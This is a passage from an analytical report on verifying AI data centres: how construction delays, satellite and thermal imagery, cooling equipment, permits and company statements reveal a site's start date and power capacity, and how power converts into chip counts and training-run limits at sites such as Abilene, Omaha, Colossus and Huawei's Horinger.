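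The date moved from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026, a delay of about 15 months. An outsider had reason to doubt the original date the day Khazna announced it, because it allowed less than a year from the start of construction, and the fastest first buildings in the American table took 16 months. The Federation's report suggests that companies may give more promotional dates early on and more realistic ones as work progresses.

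### Pauses and late projects

Microsoft paused construction on part of its Wisconsin site in January 2025. ENR's *Microsoft Pauses Construction of Portions of $3.3B Wisconsin Data Center* reports that the pause covered areas 2 and 3A, and that a company spokesperson still expected the first phase to operate in 2025. The first phase did not operate that year, although Building 1 appeared to have all its cooling and backup generators by late September. Microsoft gave 16 April 2026 as the date the building became operational.

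The pause did not lead to cancellation. By May 2026 builders had regraded Area 2 for a new design with nine buildings, and Epoch AI now projects that the whole site will reach 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028, about six times its present level. An analyst who saw work stop in 2025 should have pushed back the opening date but kept the capacity in the forecast.

Estimates of how many projects run late depend heavily on which projects the analyst counts. SynMax warned that almost 40% of American projects could run late, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. Sightline Climate estimated in February 2026 that up to half of the world's projects due that year could face delays, and that up to 11 GW of the capacity showed no sign of construction. Because construction takes at least 12 months, none of that 11 GW could open before 2027.

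Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis reply that many of these projects never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. One was Data City, a proposed 5 GW campus that was supposed to open its first 300 MW that year, although satellite images showed no physical progress. SemiAnalysis says its forecast for the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% in six months for data centres that the big cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for those that other firms build and lease out. SemiAnalysis sells this forecast, and small revisions do not show that it is accurate.

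SynMax's figures still suggest that many data centres won't open when announced. Nearly 600 projects, totalling more than 30 GW, had announced opening dates in 2026, but by April SynMax thought about 200 of them, totalling 10 GW, were likely to open that year. SynMax's *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress* reports that 79% of projects due in 2027 showed no land clearing in January 2026.

Projects that have broken ground also often open late. The developer QTS is unusual in publishing the status of its projects. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* reports that QTS had announced nearly 5 GW since January 2024, and that about a quarter of this was still under construction despite promises to open by the end of 2025. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne promised the cloud company Nebius 100 MW by the end of 2025. The shell went up quickly, but a SemiAnalysis image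 from 15 December showed that chillers were still missing for half of the first 50 MW.

Sites have also run later than Epoch AI's own forecasts. In November 2025 it expected five American sites to reach 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. Its later estimates imply that New Carlisle passed the mark in March instead of January, and Abilene in November instead of July. Meta's Prometheus was due in May, but Epoch AI now gives it 676 MW of IT power, or about 810 MW for the facility at the usual ratio of 1.2. Microsoft's site at Fayetteville, near Atlanta, was due in March and ranks below Prometheus. Colossus 2 is well past 1 GW.

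Part of the shortfall at Prometheus comes from a change in what Epoch AI counts as part of the project. In April 2026 it removed five ordinary data centres and a tent after an industry expert said they did not hold the AI chips it had assigned to them, according to its *Changelog*. Comparing old and new versions of a forecast can therefore make a correction look like a construction delay.

Some delays have causes outside the construction site. SemiAnalysis pushed back its date for an Oracle campus in New Mexico to 2029 because the campus's gas pipeline lacked approval, and other sites are waiting for a grid connection.

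### Signs that a building is running

A finished exterior is weak evidence that a data centre is operating. In March 2026 Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene looked complete, and Epoch AI counted them as running from 1 April. Three weeks later Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational at the site, which matched only the first two buildings. Epoch AI had been counting twice the site's actual IT power, and it moved the start date for Buildings 3 and 4 to late May.

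Moving fans are better evidence. Satellite cameras often record each colour a fraction of a second apart, so a turning fan blade leaves a coloured smear. At Meta's Eagle Mountain site, an image from 8 September 2025 showed smears on a few fans, with construction equipment still on site. Epoch AI took this as a sign of testing and assumed the buildings would be running 90 days later, on 7 December. The next sharp image, from May 2026, showed smears on many fans and cars parked at the entrances. The images alone only narrow the start-up to the nearly eight months between them. Fans that aren't moving are harder to interpret, since a lightly used building on a cold day may need only a few of them.

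Parked cars help date a building's start-up when an analyst can compare it with others on the same site. At Abilene, fewer cars stood beside Buildings 3 and 4 than beside the two already running. According to the Federation's report, vehicles alone show only that staff are probably there. Construction equipment is equally ambiguous because work can continue after a site opens, as it did at xAI's first Colossus site.

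Drones can film the cooling equipment up close and measure its heat. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* describes a thermal flight over Abilene in late 2025 that found all the heat exchangers on the first two buildings warm. This shows that equipment inside was turning electricity into heat, but commissioning tests also produce heat, so it is not definitive evidence of live AI work, as SynMax claims. SynMax itself expects the first heat from Buildings 3 and 4 to come from testing.

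The start date of Building 2 is uncertain by almost five months, even though the building is closely watched. The data firm Industrial Information Resources says it came online on 31 July 2025, Crusoe announced that the first phase was live on 30 September, and Epoch AI lists the building as fully operational on 24 December. The sources may be describing different events. Some companies call a site operational when it starts drawing power, others when the computers come online, and some racks may not be working in either case.

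Company statements can settle the date if they name a quantity. On 10 September 2026 an Oracle executive said that six of Abilene's eight buildings, with 618 MW, had been delivered to the customer. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows that the public figure was not updated to match until 28 October, so the latest total on a list can be weeks out of date.

The evidence for the last two buildings' start dates is weaker. In March, Building 8 looked roughly the way Building 3 had the previous September, and Epoch AI originally expected Building 3 to need seven months from that point. Adding seven months to March gave the estimate of early November for Building 8. Epoch AI has since moved Building 3's start to late May, and applying that longer interval to Building 8 would move its start to the second half of November. A quarter of the 824 MW now credited to the site depends on this comparison.

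### Measuring heat from orbit

A thermal satellite could check many more sites than a drone. SatVu's images have 3.5-metre pixels, small enough to distinguish a bank of chillers from the hall beside it. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that the images can reveal a start-up days or weeks before the owner announces it, and show which substations are under load.

These are a vendor's claims, and its main public example, the Rockdale picture, does not test them because the bitcoin mine it shows was already working. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* explains that the picture came from the company's first satellite, HotSat-1, whose camera later failed. SatVu was advertising continuous monitoring "regardless of weather" in January 2026, before the replacement, HotSat-2, launched on 30 March. Cloud blocks thermal infrared light,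 so at best the service could offer frequent images on clear days.

A proper test would use thermal images of a building taken before and after a known start date, and ideally images of an idle building nearby to show how much of the warmth comes from sunlight. Analysts who did not know the date would then try to work it out from the images. The Federation's report lists thermal imaging of working data centres as a subject for future research.

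Free thermal images are much coarser. Pixels from the American Landsat satellites are 100 metres wide, and those from NASA's MODIS instruments are about a kilometre wide. Ajman's planned footprint of 100,000 m² would fill ten Landsat pixels or a tenth of one MODIS pixel, so chillers, roofs, car parks and surrounding land would blend into a few readings.

Construction alone can raise satellite temperature readings. Plants and damp soil cool the ground as water evaporates, and builders replace them with roofs and paving that warm up in the sun. An empty warehouse would have much the same effect. At full load, the 100 MW Ajman site would release about 1,000 watts of heat per square metre of its footprint, comparable to strong midday sunshine. But fans blow most of that heat away as warm air, while the satellite mainly measures radiation from the surfaces below.

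Anyone using coarse data to look for a "data heat island", meaning local warming around a data centre, therefore has to distinguish the computers' heat from warming caused by the building. Night images help, although paving stays warm after sunset. Comparing the site with a warehouse of similar size and age also helps. Warming caused by the new surfaces should begin with clearing and construction, often more than a year before the computers start. A rise that appears only at start-up, with no new roofs or paving nearby, would be much better evidence of computing.

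## Estimating a site's power capacity

Owners rarely publish a building's power capacity, so analysts usually estimate it from the cooling equipment outside, which is hard to hide because it needs open air. Permits, substations, gas turbines and company statements also give clues, and analysts make the best estimates by comparing several of these sources.

### The cooling method

Epoch AI estimates power capacity from cooling equipment in six steps:

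1. Identify the type of cooling. Cooling towers and air-cooled chillers need different formulas, because evaporating water carries away much more heat per fan than dry air does.
2. Count the units and the fans on each one. The chillers at Stargate Abilene, for example, have 24 fans each.
3. Measure the diameter of the fans and the floor space of the unit.
4. Estimate the cooling capacity of one unit with a regression, which is a formula fitted to data. The data here are the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
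5. Multiply by the number of units and divide by the "cooling overhead" to get IT power.
6. Multiply IT power by peak PUE to get facility power.

The last two steps are:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Small errors in measuring a fan's diameter can cause larger errors in the estimated cooling capacity. A cooling tower fan 5.5 metres across is about 18 pixels wide in an image with 30 cm pixels. If the analyst misjudges the diameter by one pixel, the estimated area is off by about 11%, and so is the estimated cooling capacity if capacity is proportional to area. With 50 cm pixels, a one-pixel error changes the estimated area by about 19%.

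The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system has to remove along with the computers' heat. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* estimates, as a rule of thumb, that 60–80% of the electricity that doesn't go to the computers runs the cooling, 15–30% goes to the electrical system, mainly as conversion losses, and 5–20% goes to lighting and other uses. A site with 100 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.2 uses 20 MW of non-IT power at peak. If 12 to 16 MW of that runs the cooling, the other 4 to 8 MW becomes extra heat inside the building, which implies a cooling overhead of about 1.04 to 1.08.

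Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies such as Google and Amazon that run very large numbers of data centres) and 1.4 for everyone else. It changes these defaults if it has evidence about a particular site. The higher default is close to the Uptime Institute's average PUE of 1.44 for data centres of 30 MW or more. A site with 100 MW of IT power would have 120 MW of facility power under the lower default and 140 MW under the higher one.

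PUE can also be misleading when owners change how they cool the chips. Fans inside the servers count as IT equipment, so a site that replaces them with liquid cooling can have a higher PUE while using less electricity. Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT load, including 10 MW for server fans, and 20 MW of overheads. Removing the fans would cut the total from 120 MW to 110 MW but raise the PUE from 1.20 to 1.22.

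### Google's buildings in Omaha

Epoch AI illustrates the method with a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. In a close-up image it counts seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and its model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. It then compares this with an air permit that lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute through the towers. By the industry's standard conversion, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one cooling tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat:

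144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The two results differ by less than 1%, but the permit figure covers twice as many towers as the other. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft from Nebraska's environment department, lists 14 towers in two buildings. Each tower has two cells, and each cell circulates 5,160 gallons per minute, so the 28 cells circulate 144,480 gallons per minute. One building with seven towers therefore circulates 72,240 gallons per minute and has a cooling capacity of about 106 MW.

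Either the caption describes one building but gives the capacity of two, or the model's result is twice the permit's. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* now gives 79 MW of IT power per building, which suggests that the lower capacity is right. Epoch AI's *Google Papillion* also gives 79 MW per building for a nearby Google site whose buildings have seven towers each. The two pages rely on the same method and similar permits, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

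The backup generators are a better check. NDEE lists 81 large diesel engines for the two buildings, which can burn about 591 MW of fuel in total. Assuming 35–40% of the fuel's energy becomes electricity, they could supply 207 to 236 MW. Two buildings with 79 MW of IT power each and a peak PUE of 1.2 would need 190 MW, which the generators could cover. If each building instead had 210 MW of cooling and used most of it, the generators could carry only about half the load.

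Even the corrected figures don't fit the method perfectly. Dividing 106 MW of cooling by 79 MW of IT power gives a cooling overhead of 1.34. Cooling capacity should lie between IT power and facility power, so the overhead should be no more than the peak PUE of 1.2. Google may have installed a spare cooling tower. The other six would provide about 91 MW, for an overhead of 1.15.

The permit also measures cooling only indirectly, because it gives a flow of water, not an amount of heat. The standard conversion from flow to heat assumes that the water cools by about 5.6°C in the tower. If Google designed its towers for a 7°C drop, the same flow would remove about a quarter more heat.

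### How large the errors are

For sites where Epoch AI had another figure, such as an estimate of IT power based on the number of chips, its cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of that figure. The largest error was originally bigger, and the researchers tuned the model partly on the same reference data. A model usually fits the sites used to tune it better than new ones, so this range is probably too narrow for a site that nobody has checked.

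Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* is more cautious, stating that about 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the estimate is 100 MW, there is about an 80% chance that the true value is between 71 and 140 MW.

Larger errors are possible because the same machine can remove very different amounts of heat depending on conditions such as fan speed. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that actual cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction. Epoch AI says it has not seen errors that large, and that its results were "near-perfect" in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity. If Omaha is one of those cases and the caption's count of seven towers is correct, the model was wrong by a factor of two there.

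Spare equipment can make estimates too high. Trane's *1 GW AI Factory Reference Design*, a guide from a cooling manufacturer, recommends running the spare chillers along with the rest so that each one works below its limit. In its example, each chiller provides 730 tons of cooling instead of its maximum of 850. An analyst who multiplied the number of chillers by their maximum capacity would overestimate the cooling load by 16%.

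Any of these errors that are independent between sites partly cancel when the sites are added together. For 99 equally large sites, a typical error of about 26% per site would shrink to roughly 3% for the total. Adding more sites does not reduce an error they all share. If owners everywhere installed 16% more chillers than they needed and the model ignored this, the total would still be 16% too high.

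Mistaking the type of cooling causes the worst errors. When Epoch AI first applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI later learned that the equipment was air-cooled condensers, which blow air over coils and do not evaporate water. It now estimates that the site's first building has 369 MW of IT power, or about 443 MW of facility power using its default ratio between the two for hyperscalers, so the original result was more than three times too high.

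The type of cooling equipment matters because capacity per unit varies widely. One fan cell at Omaha handles about 7.6 MW of heat, according to the permit's figures. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counts 119 air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2 in August 2025 and puts their combined cooling capacity at roughly 200 MW, or 1.7 MW per chiller. One large tower fan can therefore remove as much heat as four or five chillers, each with many fans. The mistake in the estimate for Microsoft's building was easy to notice because the result was absurd, but an error of 50% would have looked plausible.

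The model doesn't work where the cooling is out of sight, as in Amazon's standard buildings. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely. Until then, estimates for these buildings have to come from documents, power equipment or the number of chips.

### Permits, substations, turbines and company statements

The backup generators listed in an air permit are a useful check on a site's capacity only where the owner has installed enough to power the whole site, as at Omaha. The largest AI sites increasingly have too few to do so.

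Permits can also describe planned equipment instead of what is installed. The Omaha site's construction permit, issued in 2023, allowed 176 main backup engines, while the 2025 draft operating permit covers only the 81 installed by then. An analyst who treated the earlier permit as a record of current equipment would have overestimated backup capacity by more than a factor of two. The earlier permit may still be a fair guide to the finished site, since Epoch AI expects five buildings there by 2028. Engine sizes can also differ from the plan. The owner had to file an update because 16 of the installed engines were larger than the construction permit specified (NDEE).

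A substation's capacity limits how much grid electricity a site can receive, but owners may build the substation years before they need all of that capacity. It can also be lower than the site's total power capacity if the site has its own power plant. Epoch AI describes the first substation at Stargate Abilene, with a capacity of 200 MW, as enough for the first two buildings, but its guide to the data lists their facility power as 288 MW. Gas turbines on the site could supply the difference at peak load.

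Gas turbines are just as difficult to interpret on their own, because they may provide all of a site's electricity, part of it or only backup. The initial turbines at Abilene have a combined capacity of 360 MW, according to permit documents cited by Cleanview, but the site also has a grid connection and its total capacity is much higher.

The turbines may also be off-site, where a search of the data centre's own address would miss them. SemiAnalysis' August 2025 picture of Colossus 2 shows neither a substation nor turbines, although the cooling equipment was already in place. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* explains that xAI put the turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. According to Cleanview, medium-voltage lines carry the electricity from the turbines to the data centre.

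Company statements can be more precise than any of this, but companies often don't say what their figures include. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes that the capacities of the Stargate sites have not been reported consistently. For example, Oracle posted in April 2026 that 200 MW was operational at Abilene, which fits the 206 MW of IT power in the first two buildings. A reader who took the 200 MW as facility power and divided it by a peak PUE of 1.4 would get only 143 MW of IT power. A statement may also give the planned capacity of a whole campus when only one building is open.

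If a company discloses the number and type of its chips, analysts can multiply the number by the power each chip's server draws. Epoch AI considers this more reliable than the cooling method, but such disclosures are uncommon.

### Comparing the evidence at Abilene

Abilene is the clearest published example of combining these methods. Epoch AI had six estimates of one building's facility power, some based on direct reports of power capacity and others on the building's cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value.

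The public figures for the site show why a comparison is useful. The table divides each one by the number of buildings it might cover:

| Evidence | Figure for the site | Per building |
|---|---|---|
| Two substations | 200 MW and 1 GW | 150 MW over eight buildings |
| Initial gas turbines | 360 MW | 45 MW over eight buildings, or 180 MW over two |
| Oracle's statement | 618 MW of IT power in six buildings | 103 MW of IT power, or 144 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4 |

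The estimates from the substations and from Oracle's statement are close. The turbine estimate comes close to them only if the turbines mainly serve the first two buildings, and even then it is high. An analyst with only the turbine permit could have been wrong by a factor of three.

Oracle's statement is a useful test of Epoch AI's estimate because Oracle made it in September 2026, after Epoch AI had settled on the estimate. At that time, Epoch AI expected the finished site to have 843 MW of IT power, or about 105 MW per building. It lowered the total by about 2%, to 824 MW, when it updated its list in October.

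The test was not completely independent, because the developer, Crusoe, had already reported 103 MW per building. The two companies were working on the same project and may have quoted the same design figure. Neither figure covers cooling and other overheads, so the estimate of facility power still depends on the assumed peak PUE.

### The first Colossus site

The first Colossus site in Memphis, which xAI built in a former appliance factory, is harder to measure because its equipment kept changing. Besides the 8 MW and 150 MW substations that the local utility had labelled, the Federation of American Scientists found a third in satellite images. It looked about the same size as the 150 MW one, so the federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, which would bring the total to 308 MW. In May 2025 the utility said that the site was receiving 150 MW from the first two substations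 and that xAI had requested another 150 MW through the third, for a total of 300 MW.

The simple size comparison gives a good result here, but it measures only the grid supply. xAI was also generating electricity with gas turbines. The company had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, and aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. The Federation's report calls this a clear violation. The permits understated the equipment on site, unlike the construction permit at Omaha, which overstated it.

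After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July 2025 it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12 turbines. An estimate of the site's capacity based on the number of turbines would have fallen by about two-thirds between spring and October. But Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the site's IT power at 278 MW in February 2025 and 340 MW that November, by which time it assumes the third substation was supplying the building.

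The estimate based on cooling equipment ranged from roughly 200 to 500 MW, which the Federation's report describes as in line with the published capacity of 300 MW. The range is so wide that almost any reasonable figure would have fallen inside it. The comparison may also mix different quantities, because the cooling model estimates the power of the whole facility, while the utility's 300 MW covers only electricity from the grid. At Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.4, its current estimate of 340 MW of IT power would mean about 476 MW for the whole facility, near the top of the range.

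Counting the cooling equipment was difficult because xAI was replacing it. The Federation's report describes Colossus as unusual for having both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, based on an image from October 2025. By February 2026 xAI had disconnected or removed all the chillers, so an October total of both types could have included old equipment along with its replacement. Epoch AI had lowered its estimate of IT power to 268 MW in September, when some chillers were gone and the third substation did not appear to be connected. It raised the estimate back to 340 MW in November.

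A later disclosure supports the higher estimate. When Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, it put that capacity at more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs. Epoch AI presumes that the 300 MW is IT power. If so, Epoch AI's estimate is at most about 13% too high, and may not be too high at all, because 300 MW is a minimum.

### How much images reveal about power and chips

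Analysts have shown that satellite images can give a useful estimate of a site's power capacity. An uncertainty factor of 1.4 is small enough to distinguish a 100 MW site from a 300 MW site, and to follow a campus as it grows from one building to eight. Heim and Pilz had doubted in 2024 that such images could reveal much about a site's power use or its chips.

The argument is much stronger for chips. On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI revised its estimates for Huawei's data centre in Wuhu, China. The power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW, but the estimate of computing capacity fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents because Epoch AI had changed its view of which chips were inside. An accurate power measurement would not have prevented that error.

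The best results also depend on company disclosures and permits, as well as images. At Abilene, the companies gave the figure for IT power, and in Omaha, the water flow and generator list came from the permit. For a site without either source, an analyst may have to rely on the fans alone. This matters most in countries that publish few records, where satellite images are also most needed.

Heim and Pilz are still right about actual power consumption. As the Federation's report points out, analysts can count cooling towers in an image but cannot see how fast the fans are turning. A site with enough cooling for 300 MW may be drawing only 100 MW, and finding out how much it draws requires evidence about the electricity itself.

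## Converting power into computing capacity

A site's IT power limits how many chips it can run. To estimate its computing capacity, an analyst also needs to know the type of chip, because a megawatt of new chips can do several times as much computation as a megawatt of old ones. The arithmetic is simple, and most errors come from the inputs.

### The formulas

If an owner discloses how many chips a site has, Epoch AI calculates the IT power directly:

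IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Server power per chip covers the AI chip and its share of everything else in the server, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. The IT overhead accounts for the power used by computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI sets it at 1.14 for every type of chip, based on expert advice and Nvidia's reference design for the GB200 NVL72 rack.

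Colossus 1 provides a rough test, since Anthropic disclosed that it had over 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 MW. If all the GPUs were H100s, at Parshall's figure of 1.28 kW each including the server, the formula would give:

220,000 × 1.28 kW × 1.14 ≈ 321 MW

That fits Anthropic's statement and is 6% below Epoch AI's estimate of 340 MW. Any newer chips in the mix would probably raise the result, because each tends to draw more power.

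Usually the analyst knows the power and wants the number of chips, so the formula runs the other way:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power here is the rating on the data sheet, which covers the chip alone. The server overhead is the server's total power divided by the power of its AI chips. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI calculates this overhead from data sheets. For other companies' chips, it uses a single factor of 1.74, taken from the GB200 NVL72, to cover both the server overhead and the overhead for other computing equipment. Of every 1.74 watts, 1 watt goes to the chip, about 0.53 to the rest of the server and about 0.21 to other computing equipment.

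The factor of 1.74 doesn't fit every design. For an H100 server, Parshall's figures imply a combined factor of about 2.1, so an analyst who used 1.74 would overestimate the number of H100s by 20%. Google's and Amazon's servers could differ from Nvidia's by a similar amount.

Two more steps give the computing capacity:

Peak FLOP/s = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip

H100-equivalents = peak FLOP/s ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

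### Working out which chips are inside

Epoch AI cannot see the chips inside a data centre, so it infers their type from the building's owner and opening date. It uses separate estimates of which chips each company has bought, and assumes that a chip goes into use one quarter after it is sold. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, Epoch AI infers a mix of two generations of Google's own chips, the TPU v6e and TPU v7. For a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025, it infers Nvidia's B200.

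This method can become circular. Epoch AI's estimate of xAI's chips comes from its analysis of xAI's data centres, so using it to work out which chips those data centres contain would add no information. The same is partly true of Amazon. Epoch AI says it relies only on ownership data that comes from other sources.

The method also works best for companies that buy one main type of chip at a time. When a company is switching from one generation to the next, a building could hold either generation, and the opening date may be uncertain by months. The revised estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site shows how much can depend on which chip is assumed.

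### A worked example for 100 MW

Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power and uses Nvidia B200 chips. According to Sun's comparison of Nvidia systems, the chip draws up to 1,200 watts in the GB200 version. Its peak speed is about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 8 bits.

100,000,000 W ÷ (1,200 W × 1.74) ≈ 48,000 chips

48,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s

2.4 × 10²⁰ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 121,000 H100-equivalents

Published power figures for the whole rack can be used to check the number of chips. Sun quotes 120 kW for a GB200 NVL72, while Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working* gives 145 kW. Dividing each figure by 72 chips and adding the 14% IT overhead gives about 52,600 and 43,600 chips in 100 MW, respectively. The formula's answer is within about 10% of both.

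The result is about 1,210 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Epoch AI's figures for Stargate Abilene give 1,237. Epoch AI uses the same formulas, so the close match mostly shows that it assumed chips of this generation there.

The calculation is less settled for Nvidia's newer Rubin chip. Nvidia rates it at 17.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 8 bits, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reports a power rating of 2.3 kW, raised from 1.8 kW. With those numbers and the factor of 1.74, 100 MW would power about 25,000 chips, or 221,000 H100-equivalents. But Nvidia's specification for a 100 MW site has 40,000 chips, or 354,000 H100-equivalents.

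Much of the difference comes from MaxLPS, a set of power management tools that match each chip's settings to the job it is doing. Nvidia projects that these tools, together with planning of the site's power, could let a site run up to 40% more Rubin chips on the same power. If the reported rating is right, 40,000 chips at full power would draw 92 MW and leave only 8 MW for everything else, so they probably couldn't all run at their peak together. The site may therefore never reach 354,000, which is a total of data sheet ratings.

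Uncertainty about the power used per chip makes it harder to convert between power and computing capacity. Nvidia says that a Japanese project with the company Noetra will have 27,500 Rubin chips, which is 243,000 H100-equivalents however much power they use. The IT power could be 110 MW by Epoch AI's formula, or 69 MW if Noetra fits as many chips into each megawatt as Nvidia's 100 MW design does.

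### The largest possible training run

Computing capacity also limits how large a model a site can train in a given time. If the 100 MW site with B200s spent 100 days on one training run at 40% of its theoretical peak, the total would be:

2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This limit is about 1.7 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The calculation assumes that every chip works on a single job for the whole period. A real run at the site would almost certainly be smaller, because AI companies also need chips for experiments and to answer users. If the company gave half the chips to the run, the limit would fall to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

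The 40% figure is also an assumption. Chips working on the same model have to exchange data. Epoch AI notes that this takes up more time when a run uses tens of thousands of chips, leaving their arithmetic units idle. A broken chip or cable can also interrupt the run. At 30% of peak instead of 40%, the limit would be about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

This ceiling applies only to one site, one length of run and one number format. A company could exceed it by training for 200 days, connecting several sites or using 4-bit numbers, for which Nvidia lists the Rubin chip at twice its 8-bit rate. To rule out a training run above a given limit, an inspector would have to allow for all three.

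In November 2025 Epoch AI expected that the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents if trends held. On the figures above, that would take about 2.1 GW of IT power with B200s, or 0.7 GW with Rubin chips in Nvidia's design. A forecaster who assumed the run needed a 2 GW building could therefore overlook a smaller one that could host it.

### Why computing grows faster than power

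Google's site in Omaha is a clear example because each building has the same estimated IT power. The computing figures come from Epoch AI, and those for the last two buildings are projections.

| Building | Opens | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 | 1,410 |
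| 4 | January 2028 | 79 MW | 304,000 | 3,850 |
| 5 | July 2028 | 79 MW | 401,000 | 5,080 |

IT power at the site should rise from 237 MW now to 395 MW when the fifth building opens, a factor of 1.7. Over the same period, computing capacity should rise from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents, a factor of 4.5. Estimating the growth in computing capacity from power alone would therefore miss most of it.

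The projection is far from certain. In May 2026 the land for Buildings 4 and 5 was cleared but still empty, and the projection assumes more computing per megawatt than even Nvidia's tightly packed Rubin design provides. The first three buildings are more reliable evidence, though Epoch AI also had to infer which chips they use. Computing per megawatt grew about 1.6-fold a year between the first building and the third. The projection assumes that this growth speeds up to almost 1.9-fold a year for the last two.

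A rate of 1.6-fold a year also matches the estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite for chips in general. Other comparisons give somewhat lower rates. One megawatt can run about 685 H100s, which first shipped in 2022, once server and IT overheads are included. With Rubin chips in 2026, a megawatt provides between 2,210 and 3,540 H100-equivalents, depending on how closely the owner packs the chips, an increase of 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year. The doubling times that Epoch AI gives for single-site records, seven months for computing and ten for power, imply that computing per megawatt grows about 1.4-fold a year.

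Chip makers often advertise much larger gains than their data sheet ratings imply. Epoch AI's report on Huawei's chips cites Nvidia's claim that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200. Nvidia claims up to 10 times for producing answers from one model. The data sheet ratings at 8 bits give only 1.8 times per watt of chip power, or 2.9 times per megawatt with Nvidia's tighter packing. Nvidia also projects that Rubin can train a very large model with a quarter as many chips, but each chip draws nearly twice the power, so the gain per watt would be about 2.1 times. The larger claims may be accurate for the jobs they describe, but using them would inflate an estimate of peak FLOP/s.

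The average efficiency of all installed chips rises slowly because old buildings keep running. Omaha's third building has 2.8 times the computing capacity per megawatt of the first, but the average for all three is only 1.7 times that of the first. Multiplying a country's total AI power capacity by the efficiency of the latest chip would therefore greatly overestimate its computing capacity.

The gap between growth in computing and growth in electricity use was even wider before the AI boom. Masanet and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, calculated that the world's data centres handled 6.5 times as many computing workloads in 2018 as in 2010 but used only about 6% more electricity. Workloads per unit of electricity therefore grew about 1.25-fold a year. Workloads are a looser measure than FLOP, and part of the gain came from keeping servers busier.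 In AI, computing capacity is growing through both efficiency gains and a rapid increase in power capacity.

### Equal power in different countries

Computing capacity per megawatt also varies between countries, because not every country can buy the same chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Huawei is China's largest designer of AI chips, but American export controls limit its access to advanced chip manufacturing and memory.

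The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye leave out the North zone because AI servers would need much more cooling than is visible there. Some of its roofs have three cooling towers, and others have no visible cooling. In the other two zones, four apparently finished buildings could support 286 MW of IT power, according to the cooling model. Three of them were running by August 2026.

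Rack occupancy in the surrounding district is reportedly about 76%. Multiplying 286 MW by 76% gives 217 MW. This is close to the 216 MW that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* forecasts once the fourth building opens in December, which includes 170 MW from the three buildings already running.

Cottier and Bye infer the number of chips from Huawei's sales, allowing four months between sale and use. This gives about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. They rate a 910C at 0.76 H100-equivalents, compared with about 2.5 for Nvidia's B200. The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

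Horinger therefore has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and Abilene has 2.6 times as many. Abilene has 4.8 times Horinger's IT power but 12.6 times its computing capacity. Even at the top of the interval, Horinger would have about 830 H100-equivalents per megawatt, two-thirds of Abilene's figure.

The power use of Huawei's systems supports this. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend chips, draws 559 kW, almost four times as much as Nvidia's 72-chip rack, and Tom's Hardware says it is 2.3 times less efficient. At CloudMatrix's power per chip, plus the 14% IT overhead, 170 MW would supply about 102,000 chips, 9% fewer than Cottier and Bye's estimate. They also compare their estimate with sales. It implies that by August, Horinger would have used about 11% of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold in time to install, which is plausible for one of the country's largest sites.

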